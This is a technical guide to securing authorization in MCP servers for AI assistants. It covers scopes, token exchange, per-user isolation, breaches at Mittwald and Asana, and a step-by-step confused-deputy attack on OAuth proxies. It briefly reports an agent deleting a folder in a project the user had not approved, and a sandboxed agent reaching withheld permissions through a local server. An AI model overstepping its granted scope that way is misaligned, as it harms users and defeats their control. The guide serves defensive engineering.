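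```

The `type` determines which other fields are allowed and what they mean. A payment service could define a type with a maximum amount and a recipient. The authorization server shows Ana the details and, if she approves, attaches them to the token for the MCP server to enforce. To do this properly, the authorization server must be able to interpret the details. A general login service has no information about whether `finance/q3` exists or how to describe it to Ana, so someone has to configure it with the terms used by each server it protects.

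MCP's authorization rules don't adopt RFC 9396, so an ordinary MCP client has no instructions for sending these details, and a server that required them would reject it. The metadata file that MCP servers already publish has an optional field for listing supported types, `authorization_details_types_supported`. A company that controls the client, the login service and the server could therefore use the standard today, but it isn't yet realistic for a server open to any client.

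### Checking the arguments of a call

A server can enforce narrow limits without putting them in the token, since every call contains the path, recipient or amount. The document server could let agents edit only under `finance/q3` by checking the path in each call. The client doesn't need to support this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the arguments of a call as a separate level of least privilege, alongside the choice of tools and the amount of data returned to the model.

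Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a common format for such checks. AuthZEN is a standard way for a program to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action. Under the proposal, each tool's description specifies how to build the question from the token and the arguments. For Ana's edit, the server would send:

```
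{"subject": {"type": "user", "id": "ana"},
 "action": {"name": "edit_document"},
 "resource": {"type": "document", "id": "finance/q3-budget.xlsx"},
 "context": {"agent": "https://assistant.example/client.json"}}
```

The policy service permits or denies the call, and the server enforces the decision. A tool that copies a file would need two checks, one for reading the source and one for writing to the destination. The February 2026 text is a first draft and is not part of MCP, and one of its examples omits a mandatory field. Developers can write the same checks in their own code, which is simpler for a small server. To limit total spending, the server has to keep a running total, because ten payments of 400 euros would each be allowed under a 500-euro limit per payment.

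The host can check arguments too. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that records what a user has approved, such as reading files in one project, and asks for approval again when a call goes beyond that. They replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved. Permission for a whole tool caught none of these, as expected. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model assesses whether each call is risky, caught six. ConLeash caught 278, or 95.5%.

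The researchers identified the 291 calls using the definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces, which favours their program. Claude Code's mode is also meant to catch dangerous actions, not changes of project. The comparison still shows how much a tool's name leaves out: in one session, the agent was working in one project and deleted a folder in another, with the same kind of permission. A check in the host doesn't protect against a stolen token, because the thief can call the server directly, so limits that still work after a theft have to be on the server or in the token.

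### Hiding tools

A server that lists only the tools the caller's scopes allow also gives the model fewer tools to read through. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes a server that reads the token's scopes after login and silently removes every tool they don't cover.

Hiding tools conflicts with step-up. If Ana's token has only `files:read` and the server hides `edit_document`, the model never calls it, so the server never sends the 403 reply that would give Ana the chance to approve the edit. In a request for changes to the official C# SDK, mikekistler writes that the SDK's authorization filters hide protected tools, so developers who want step-up need another mechanism that leaves the tools visible and returns the 403.

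GitHub's MCP server hides tools that a classic personal access token doesn't cover, because nobody can add scopes to that token in the middle of a task. With OAuth, the server shows all tools and requests further scopes when needed, according to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of GitHub's documentation. Another sensible rule is to hide only what the user could never do. If Ana may not delete any file, no consent page will change that, so the server can hide `delete_document` from her.

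Caching can also cause problems for filtered lists. Under the July revision, a server marks each list as "public" if different users may share a stored copy, or "private" if it belongs to one login. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that the Python SDK marks lists private by default and gives them no storage time. If a developer marked an administrator's list public, a shared gateway could show it to Ana. If her client stores a list for an hour, a tool she gains through a step-up may not appear until the hour is over.

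Hiding a tool doesn't stop a client from calling it. Ana's client may still have a tool list from before an administrator reduced her access, and a thief can often find tool names in public documentation. Okta's server therefore checks the scope again when a call arrives. Developers can test whether their server refuses such calls by using a read-only token to call a hidden tool directly.

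## How should an MCP server call another service for the user?

When Ana's assistant shares a file, the document server emails the recipient a link from her own mailbox. To do that, it has to call the company's mail provider, an outside service with its own login. Ana's assistant is a client of the document server, and the document server is now also a client of the mail provider. Each connection needs its own token:

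| | Assistant to document server | Document server to mail provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | `https://login.example.com` | `https://login.mail.example` |
| Audience | `https://docs.example.com/mcp` | `https://api.mail.example` |
| Scope | `files:share` | `mail.send` |
| Program that holds the token | Ana's assistant | The document server |

Zhou and colleagues found a second login to an outside service on 81 of the 119 MCP servers they could test.

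### Why one token can't do both jobs

The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. A developer therefore may not avoid the second login by having the assistant obtain a token for the mail provider and send it to the document server to forward. The protocol also requires a server to check that every token it receives was issued for that server. The draft of the protocol's next revision keeps both rules.

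Suppose the document server limits each person to sharing 20 files a day. With token passthrough, the assistant holds a token that works directly at the mail provider, so a thief who copies it can bypass the document server and its limit. According to Model Context Protocol, the upstream service's logs may show a different caller from the server that forwarded the request, and the MCP server may be unable to read the token or tell its own clients apart. Thieves can also use a server that forwards tokens unchecked to relay tokens they stole elsewhere.

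Obsidian Security found a server, which it doesn't name, whose access token contained the user's name and access key for the service behind it. Anyone who stole that token could call the service directly.

In *MCP's identity crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 revision forbade passthrough without offering a standard way to log in upstream, so even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The complaint was fair at the time, but the next revision, dated eight days after the post, added a way to send the user to an upstream login.

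### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its legitimate authority for someone who has no right to it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

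Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the user's. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant changing the compiler whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write to the file.

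An MCP server that uses an administrator's account acts on a file path Ana chose with authority she doesn't have, like the compiler in Hardy's example. Using Ana's own upstream token avoids this, but the token covers every file she can open, whereas one of Hardy's capabilities would cover only the file she asked for.

### How an old consent lets in a new client

In MCP, the problem usually involves a proxy, an MCP server that offers its own login to MCP clients and passes each login on to an existing service. Suppose the mail provider runs a proxy at `https://mcp.mail.example`. The provider's login service doesn't accept dynamic registration, so the provider registers the proxy once, with the fixed client ID `mail-mcp`. Every MCP client that connects through the proxy then appears to the login service as `mail-mcp`.

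Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Ana connects her assistant through the proxy and approves `mail-mcp` on the provider's consent page. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, with `https://evil.example/callback` as its callback address, and sends Ana a link that starts a login for this client.
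3. Ana clicks the link. The proxy redirects her browser to the provider, again as `mail-mcp`.
4. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy receives the provider's authorization code, issues a code of its own and sends it to `evil.example`.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can now use Ana's mailbox through the proxy.

Ana can't protect herself by reading carefully, since she sees no consent page. The proxy is the confused deputy because it acts for a client she has never heard of, using the access she gave it.

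The proxy must get each user's consent separately for each client. It must record which client IDs the user has approved, and check that record before redirecting them to the provider. If the user hasn't approved the client, the proxy must show its own page with the client's name, the upstream permissions and the callback address. Ana has approved her assistant but not the attacker's client, so she would see a page showing `evil.example`.

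The rule in the authorization specification mentions only dynamically registered clients. A proxy should also ask for the user's consent for clients that identify themselves with a metadata document, because an attacker could publish one with a hostile callback address.

A consent page alone isn't enough. Square's MCP server had one, and researchers at Obsidian Security got past it by approving the page in the attacker's browser. When the server redirected that browser to Square's login service, they stopped the redirect, copied the address and sent it to the victim. The victim's click opened the login service directly, and the service skipped its approval prompt because of an earlier approval. That single click gave the attacker access to the victim's transaction history and bank account details.

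To prevent this, the proxy has to check that the same browser approves the client and returns from the upstream login. After the approval, it sets a cookie and links it to a random `state` value. The victim's browser doesn't have the cookie, so the proxy rejects the reply. The proxy must not set the cookie before the approval, or an attacker's link could plant a valid one in Ana's browser without her approving anything. The `state` value should also work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

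An attacker who controls another subdomain of the same site may still be able to plant a cookie. Obsidian Security demonstrated this against the website builder Wix by simulating a subdomain takeover. Browsers refuse such a cookie if its name starts with `__Host-`, and the protocol's guidance now requires that prefix for consent cookies.

Shared software can spread the flaw to many servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes how FastMCP's OAuth proxy didn't properly check the user's consent when GitHub returned an authorization code. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications the user has already authorized. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10, and FastMCP 3.2.0 fixes it.

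### A return address in the state value

When the provider's reply arrives, the proxy has to know which client is waiting for it. Of the 81 servers with a second login, 40 put this information in the `state` value that travels through the user's browser, according to Zhou and colleagues. Decoded, such a value might be:

```
{"client_id": "c81f40",
 "redirect_uri": "http://localhost:3000/callback"}
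```

An attacker can start a login, decode the value, change the address to `https://evil.example/callback`, re-encode the value and send Ana the link. When she logs in at the real provider, the proxy sends the authorization code to the altered address. Seven servers accepted an altered address, including one that manages customers' database projects.

The simplest fix is to send a random string as `state` and keep the client's details on the server. Signing the details would also reveal any change, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Square, because the attacker used an unaltered `state` value from a genuine login. The proxy therefore also needs the cookie check.

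### PKCE on only one of the two logins

On 12 servers, the login from the client to the MCP server used PKCE, but the login from the MCP server to the upstream service did not.

An attacker might find one of Ana's unused upstream codes in a log. They usually can't exchange it directly, because the provider also requires the MCP server's client secret. But they can start a login at the MCP server and put Ana's code into the reply in place of their own. The server then adds its secret, exchanges the code and attaches Ana's mail token to the attacker's account.

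If the server also used PKCE for the upstream login, it would send the verifier from the attacker's login. That verifier wouldn't match the challenge from Ana's login, so the provider would refuse the exchange. Developers can check whether their server uses PKCE here by looking for `code_challenge` in the address of the second login page.

Zhou and colleagues found at least one of these two faults on 18 servers, or 22% of those with a second login.

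### Asking for upstream access during a task

A proxy requests upstream access when the user first connects. The document server doesn't need access to Ana's mailbox until she shares a file, so it should request it only then.

An MCP server requests information from the user through elicitation. In form mode, the client shows a form and receives the answers. Servers must not use form mode for passwords, API keys or tokens, because the client would see them. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson) proposed URL mode for credentials, logins to outside services and payments. The server supplies a web address, and the user enters the sensitive information in a browser, where neither the client nor the model can see it.

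When Ana first shares a file, the document server answers the tool call like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 21,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "connect_mail": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "url",
         "url": "https://docs.example.com/connect?request=8fK2",
         "message": "Connect your mailbox to send the link."}}},
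   "requestState": "<protected value>"}}
```

The rest follows the pattern in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026):

1. The assistant shows Ana the full address and opens it in her browser only if she agrees.
2. The document server checks that the person in the browser is the user who made the tool call.
3. It redirects her to the mail provider, where she logs in and approves `mail.send`.
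4. The provider sends a code to the document server, which exchanges it for a token and stores the token under Ana's identity.
5. The assistant repeats the tool call. The server finds the token and sends the email.

Without the check in step 2, an attacker with an account on the document server could start a request and send Ana the link. She would approve it, thinking she was connecting her own account, and the server would store her mail token under the attacker's account. The link therefore leads to the document server's own page instead of directly to the provider, so that the server can compare the user in the browser session with the user named in the access token. The link must not contain personal information or log anyone in, since a malicious client could use it.

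The risk is older than MCP. *Back to the Future* (Luo, 2025) describes earlier research on 24 major platforms that connect to users' other accounts, including smart-home and voice-assistant services. That research found three new types of attack that link an account to the wrong user, some of which needed only one click.

Many upstream services don't support OAuth, as Trail of Bits noted in 2025. For those, the page can be a form where Ana pastes an API key, which keeps the key out of her chat log and configuration file.

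URL mode doesn't replace the login to the MCP server or change the assistant's own token. A server may use URL mode only if the client declares support for it, so the server needs another method for other clients, such as a settings page on its website.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

URL mode first appeared in the November 2025 revision. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that a server could then send the client its own request while the original tool call stayed open. The server could also notify the client when the user had finished in the browser, using an `elicitationId` to match the notification to the request.

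The July revision removed the notification, the identifier and all requests that a server starts by itself. The server now ends the call with the `input_required` result above, and the client gets the outcome by retrying the call. The retry includes `"action": "accept"`, which means only that Ana agreed to open the page. If she hasn't finished logging in, the server can wait or return another `input_required` result.

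The client also returns the `requestState` value unchanged. The server can use it to store whatever it needs to continue, so a different copy of the server can handle the second attempt. Because the value passes through the client, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the value affects what a caller may do, the server must sign or encrypt it in a way that reveals changes. The server should also include the user, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the value, and check all three when it comes back. Somebody could still submit the same value twice before it expires, so a server that needs it to work only once has to record used values.

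### Storing upstream tokens

A server that uses this method needs a database for its users' upstream tokens. The Model Context Protocol requires the server to protect this database, tie each token to a verified user and never send the tokens to the client. The server should take the user's identity from the access token, because anyone can type "I am Ana" into a chat.

Such a database is as attractive to thieves as the keys that passed through Smithery. If the document server requests only `mail.send` instead of full mailbox access, a thief at least can't read Ana's mail. Disconnecting her assistant from the document server doesn't cancel the mail token, because a different authorization server issued it. The document server should therefore let Ana disconnect her mailbox, and should revoke and delete the token when she does so or leaves the company.

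### Token exchange

The company's document store is an internal service that trusts `login.example.com`, where Ana has already logged in. A second login would only interrupt her. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define a way for the document server to trade the token it received for one that works at the store. The request looks like this, without the usual encoding of special characters:

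```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <document server's ID and secret>

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<Ana's access token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<document server's own token>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
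&resource=https://store.example.com/api
&scope=files:read
```

The subject is the person for whom the server is acting, and the actor is the program doing the work. The new token can name both:

```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "https://docs.example.com/mcp"},
 "aud": "https://store.example.com/api",
 "scope": "files:read",
 "exp": 1796468460}
```

The store applies Ana's permissions because `sub` names her, and can log that the document server made the request because `act` names it. The document server sends Ana's original token only to the service that issued it, and the store receives a token whose audience is the store, so this isn't token passthrough.

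Jones and colleagues call this delegation. If the server omits the actor token, the result is impersonation, in which the store can't distinguish the document server from Ana. The access is the same, but the log is less useful.

The authorization server has to decide which programs may exchange whose tokens. The optional `may_act` field in Ana's original token can name the program allowed to act for her. The authorization server should also require the document server to authenticate itself, because otherwise anyone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

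The document server doesn't have to store anything for each user, because it can request a new token whenever Ana makes a call. The token in the standard's example lasts one minute. A short lifetime matters because revoking the original token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. The authorization server doesn't normally issue a refresh token for an exchange, so the assistant has to keep renewing Ana's original token during a job that runs overnight.

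Token exchange works only if the upstream service accepts tokens from the authorization server that performs it. The standard defines the messages but leaves the companies involved to arrange that trust, and an outside mail provider has no reason to accept tokens from `login.example.com` without an agreement. Products also differ in how they describe the actor. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing specifications don't provide one. A company should test whether its upstream service reads the `act` claim before relying on it for an audit.

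### Service accounts

Some upstream services, such as an old database with a single login, can't distinguish between users. The MCP server then has to use its own service account and enforce Ana's limits itself. To do this, it needs an up-to-date source for her permissions and its own log of who made each call.

This brings back Hardy's problem, because the server has more authority than the person asking. If a developer forgets the check in one of six tools, that tool gives every user the account's full access. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* predicts that attackers will look for the service account passwords that developers create for agents, and warns that broad permissions will increase the losses. The operator should limit the account to the data and operations that the server's tools need.

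### Choosing a design

| | Second OAuth login | Token exchange | Service account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces Ana's own limits | The upstream service | The upstream service | The MCP server |
| Whom the upstream service can log | Ana and the MCP server's client ID | Ana, and the MCP server if the token has `act` | The service account |
| What the MCP server stores | A token for each user | Its own credential | One credential for everybody |
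| What the user has to do | Approve each upstream service once | Usually nothing more | Nothing more |
| Where it works | Services with their own OAuth login | Services that trust the same authorization server | Almost anywhere |

Token exchange is the best choice for internal services that support it, because it keeps Ana's limits in place without storing long-lived tokens. For outside services, a second login is usually the only way to keep those limits. When users' permissions differ, a service account is reasonable only if the upstream service offers nothing better and the operator is prepared to test the permission check in every tool.

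## How does a server keep its users' permissions apart?

With second logins or token exchange, the document server gets a separate upstream credential for each user. One running copy of the server may hold credentials for Ana, Ben and fifty colleagues at once. It can check every login correctly and still give Ana's files to Ben, either by using her credential for his request or by sending him a reply meant for her.

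### How one user gets another's access

The simplest mistake is to store a login in one place for everybody:

```python
store_token = None

def read_document(caller, path):
    global store_token
    if store_token is None:
        store_token = get_store_token(caller)
    return store.read(path, store_token)
```

If Ana makes the first call after the server starts, `store_token` holds her credential, and the server uses it for everyone who calls later. Ben logs in as himself, but the document store receives Ana's credential and applies her permissions. A developer who tests the server with only one user won't notice. Cached results can cause the same problem. If the server caches the budget using only its path as the key, Ben can get Ana's copy without the store checking his permissions.

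An attacker can also gain access through a session, which is a server's record of one caller's earlier requests, stored under an ID. If the server checks the access token only when the session starts and then accepts the ID alone, anyone with the ID can act as the user who started the session.

A missing permission check has the same effect on a server that uses its own service account, for example if somebody adds an `export_folder` tool without one.

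Finally, a server can choose the right credential, read the right file and then send the answer to the wrong person.

### Replies to the wrong client

The official TypeScript SDK had this last fault (CVE-2026-111770). Cornelißen considers it the most serious of the five flaws that the SDK's maintainers disclosed on 20 October 2026.

Every MCP request has a number, and the reply repeats it so that the two can be matched. The SDK's clients all count up from 0, so two clients often use the same number at the same time. This is harmless if the server handles each client with separate objects. The flaw affected HTTP servers that created one server or transport object at startup and used it for all clients. For example:

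1. Ana's client sends request 7, which reads the budget and takes two seconds.
2. Ben's client sends its own request 7 a moment later, and the server now links that number to Ben's connection.
3. The server finishes reading the budget, looks up number 7 and sends the file to Ben.

The leak can happen without Ben doing anything malicious. The store's access list can't prevent it, because the server read the file for Ana, who is allowed to see it.

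The flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of `@modelcontextprotocol/server`. The official packages that connect the SDK to web frameworks such as Express and Fastify showed the unsafe pattern in their examples, so many developers probably copied it. Version 2.3.0 no longer allows the server and transport objects to be shared, so an affected server stops working properly after the update until its developer makes it create a new pair for each request or each session. The SDK's `createMcpHandler()` function can do this. Creating separate pairs also protects servers that still run an older version.

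The 1.x line had a very similar flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists it for versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The maintainers fixed it in 1.26.0. Kodem's *CVE-2026-25536* also attributes it to colliding message numbers. Since the fault came back in the 2.x packages, developers should test for it themselves. They can have two clients send different requests with the same number, make the first request slow to finish, and check that each client gets its own answer.

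### Asana and n8n-MCP

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug might have let users see other organisations' data. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to date from the first release, so the exposure could have lasted almost five weeks. Asana took the server offline when it found the bug and notified customers on 16 June. The server was offline for nearly two weeks, according to Lyons. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists tasks, comments, project details and uploaded files among the exposed data.

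SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the flaw to incompletely enforced access control, which let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. The server apparently restricted access by data type but not by customer.

Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data. It still asked customers to look for and delete other organisations' information, presumably because it couldn't rule out either possibility. An AI assistant makes this search harder. A person who opens a stranger's project will probably notice, but a model may include a stranger's task in a weekly summary without anybody realising where it came from. SANS therefore recommends reviewing AI-generated summaries as well as logs.

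n8n-MCP connects assistants to n8n, a tool for automating workflows. One copy can serve several tenants, which are customers or teams whose data should stay separate. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55608* (2026), a logged-in tenant could read or delete workflow backups left over from before the operator switched to serving several tenants. These backups belonged to a default area and not to any tenant. The severity is only 4.2 out of 10, and version 2.57.4 fixes the flaw. Other developers could easily make the same mistake, because any server that starts with one user and adds more later will have old data without an owner.

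### The Mittwald breach

The session tokens stolen from the web host Mittwald gave access to mStudio, the control panel where its customers, mainly web agencies, manage their projects. David and KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) give the following timeline, based on the company's own reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, behaves like a normal customer and tries simple attacks |
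| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, identifies the MCP server as the way in and switches it off |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, and disables mStudio logins and SSH (remote command-line access) |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects, and further scans find no others |
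| 7 November | Mittwald restores mStudio and SSH |
| Night before 12 November | The attackers exploit a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald shuts down mStudio and SSH again |
| 13 November | Mittwald restores access but leaves the MCP server off |

The second attack did not come through the MCP server. Mittwald said it had found no access to internal systems in that attack, and customers' websites and mailboxes kept running.

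Each stolen token carried only one customer's rights, as a per-user credential should. But the server held such tokens for many customers, so one flaw could expose them all. Each token also worked for every project its owner could reach, which for an agency could mean dozens of clients' websites. KIberblick advises customers of similar services to check whether they can restrict a token to particular projects or to read-only access.

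Mittwald revoked all the tokens, but an intruder could already have used one to create another way in. The company therefore told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to look for unfamiliar API keys and SSH users, and to replace any passwords stored in their projects for databases, mail and outside services.

Mittwald hasn't explained the flaw. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that it's unclear whether the fault was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. The flaw could have been a badly separated cache, a missing check or a more ordinary web vulnerability. Mittwald announced a detailed report for the week of 9 November but had not published it by 13 November.

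The public also doesn't know how much data the attacker took. *Mittwald gehackt*, by the competing host Cyberdine Systems, reports that some projects show signs that somebody retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald is informing those customers individually and has found no sign that customer data has been published.

Managing director Robert Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can be just as fast. Martin notes that the company gave no other evidence and didn't immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from scripts.

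### How common is the problem?

Huang and colleagues searched for these faults in the code of 6,137 published MCP servers, 2,421 of them in Python and the rest in JavaScript or TypeScript. They call the problem caller identity confusion, meaning that a server's authorization isn't tied to whoever is making the call. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

1. It finds the point where a `tools/call` request starts to run a tool's code. Developers register tools in different ways, and the program recognises seven of them.
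2. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or calling an outside service. It looks for an authorization check on each path.
3. If a path contains authorization code but it's unclear whether the check applies to every call, the program runs the server and calls the tool. If the call succeeds without a refusal, anyone who can reach the server can use the tool under the login it already holds.

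The researchers classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as vulnerable. Their figures by category add up as follows:

| Fault | What the server does | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authorization | Runs the tool for any caller | 1,279 |
| Cached authorization | Checks once, for example at startup, and reuses the result | 242 |
| Unreliable authorization at run time | Checks during calls, but relies on shared memory or applies the checks inconsistently | 1,639 |

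The rows add up to more than 2,846, presumably because one server can have tools with different faults. The paper emphasises servers that log in once and reuse the result, but they are the smallest group. The largest group covers a wide range of partial checks, so its servers probably vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

In the researchers' evaluation, the program detected 92.3% of authorization checks in Python projects and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. A missed check can make a safe server look vulnerable, which would raise the total.

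Huang and colleagues are particularly concerned about developer tools, but these were insecure about as often as servers overall. They found 52% of developer tools insecure, compared with 52.7% of all servers (2,846 of 5,400). Both percentages leave out servers classified as neither secure nor vulnerable, which the 46.4% includes. Popular servers were secure less often. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 23 (35%) were secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer.

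One server the paper describes passed its callers' input to the version-control program Git without checking who they were. Git lets users choose which program it opens as a text editor, so a caller could change that setting to run any command. Two others let any caller control a browser or the mouse and keyboard. A server for the chat service Slack and one for Amazon's cloud billing each logged in once with powerful credentials and then used them for everybody. Only the Slack and billing servers let one caller use a login meant for another, while the other three had no authentication.

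In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of these flaws, and the developers of a third project had fixed theirs in the latest release.

### Does this matter on a personal computer?

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send calls over a network to a server where a user has already logged in. They tested code on their own machines and didn't measure how many installed servers an outsider can reach. The 46.4% is therefore the share of published servers that could be unsafe if several callers use them.

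Many of those servers will only ever have one user. A stdio server, for example, serves only the host that started it. If a mail server on Ana's laptop logs in once and reuses the login all day, there are no other users whose requests could run under it. MCPAuthChecker might still count this server as vulnerable, because the program tested local and web-based servers through the same proxy.

The same code becomes more dangerous as more callers can reach it:

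| How the server runs | Who can call it | Who can use Ana's cached login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stdio on Ana's laptop | The host that started it | Only Ana's assistant |
| HTTP on her laptop, local connections only | Any program on the laptop | Her other agents, and other people's accounts on that laptop |
| HTTP on her laptop, open to the network | Any device that can reach it | Potentially strangers |
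| Shared remote server | All of its users | Her colleagues, or other customers |

A local HTTP server with a cached login can let a sandboxed agent act with permissions that the sandbox was supposed to withhold. This can happen if Ana runs an agent in a sandbox that blocks access to her files but allows connections to local addresses. The server matters less for malware running under her account without a sandbox, since that malware could probably steal her credentials directly.

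A tool that one person wrote for stdio may later run on a team machine, because everybody wants it and switching to HTTP takes only a small code change. A shortcut that was harmless with one user then causes a leak between users.

### Checking the caller, the cache and the tool

A shared server should identify the caller on every request, using the access token it has just verified. The identity should include the issuer as well as the user's ID, because the server may trust several authorization servers, and two of them may each have a user called `ana`. If the server has several customers, the identity should also include the tenant. The server should never take the identity from a tool argument such as `user_id`, which the model fills in.

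Huang and colleagues' sample code for a fix has a related flaw. It reads one token from a file and starts a session if the name that the client sends matches the stored one. The client chooses this name, so an attacker who knows the right name gets a session with the stored token. The comparison should use an identity that the server has verified.

Next, the server should store everything it remembers under the user it belongs to. The corrected document server might look like this:

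```python
store_tokens = {}
REQUIRED = {"read_document": "files:read",
            "edit_document": "files:write",
            "share_document": "files:share"}

def call_tool(request, name, args):
    user = verified_user(request)     # issuer and user ID from the token
    if name not in REQUIRED:
        raise Forbidden()
    require_scope(request, REQUIRED[name])
    return TOOLS[name](request, user, **args)

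def read_document(request, user, path):
    if user not in store_tokens:
        store_tokens[user] = get_store_token(request)
    return store.read(path, store_tokens[user])
```

A real server would also delete each stored token when it expires or the user disconnects. Cached files need the same treatment, with both the user and the path in the key. This makes the cache less useful, because the server keeps a separate copy of the budget for each reader. The server could instead keep one copy and check with the store that the caller may read the file before returning it. This would avoid transferring the file again but still require a request to the store each time.

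A server must also keep users' permissions apart in work that continues in the background. If a tool queues a long export, the job must record which user asked for it. Otherwise, the program that processes the queue may run every job under its own account.

Every call goes through the `call_tool` function, which handles the check for each tool and refuses any tool without an entry in `REQUIRED`. If a developer adds `export_folder` and forgets to assign a scope, the tool fails the first time somebody tries it. If each tool did its own check instead, the same oversight would leave `export_folder` open to everyone.

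Developers should test every tool with at least two accounts. Ben should try to open Ana's files both before and after she has used the server, because the mistake in the first code sample appears only when she calls the server before he does.

### Row-level security

The database or upstream service should enforce the user's permissions, so a mistake in one tool doesn't expose everything. Trend Micro recommends delegating a token to the data source so each request runs within those permissions. The server can get this token through a second login or token exchange.

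A database with a single login for the whole server can't use such tokens. Some databases offer row-level security instead, which means that the database itself decides which rows each query may see or change. Suppose the document store is a PostgreSQL database with 2,000 rows in a table called `files`. A second table, `file_access`, lists who may read each file and whether they may also edit it. An administrator sets up two rules:

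```sql
ALTER TABLE files ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY can_read ON files FOR SELECT USING (
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM file_access a
          WHERE a.file_id = files.id
            AND a.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id', true)));

CREATE POLICY can_edit ON files FOR UPDATE USING (
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM file_access a
          WHERE a.file_id = files.id AND a.may_edit
            AND a.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id', true)));
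```

For each tool call, the server sets `app.user_id` to the user from the verified token and then runs its query:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.user_id', 'ana', true);
SELECT id, path FROM files;
COMMIT;
```

The query asks for every file, as if the developer had forgotten to filter by user. PostgreSQL still returns only the 40 files that Ana may read:

| Situation | Files a query can read | Files a query can edit |
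| --- | --- | --- |
| `app.user_id` is `ana` | 40 | 12 |
| The developer forgot to set `app.user_id` | 0 | 0 |
| The server logs in as the owner of the table | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last row is a common mistake. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply these rules to a table's owner, and it never applies them to database administrators. The MCP server needs an ordinary database account that cannot change `file_access`.

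The final `true` in `set_config` limits the setting to one transaction. Servers usually keep a pool of open database connections and reuse them for different people. With `false`, Ana's name would stay on the connection after her call. If Ben's call used that connection next and the code didn't set his name, he would get Ana's files, which is the same mistake as the cached login.

The rules also protect old data, because a file with no entry in `file_access` is invisible to everyone. In n8n-MCP, by contrast, tenants could access backups that had no owner. An administrator who wants to make old files available should assign them to someone rather than add an exception for rows without an owner.

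Row-level security doesn't replace the scope check. If Ana grants only `files:read`, the database will still let the server edit her 12 files, because it has no information about the token. Row-level security also fails if a tool lets the model write its own SQL, since the model could call `set_config` with the finance director's name. A server with such a tool needs a separate database login for each user. The database also can't stop a reply from going to the wrong client after the query finishes.

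### State without protocol sessions

Earlier revisions of MCP let a server give the client a session ID, which the client sent with its later requests. Some developers could mistake this ID for proof of identity. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that requires a login has to check the access token on every request, and any copy of the server can handle the next request without session data from another copy.

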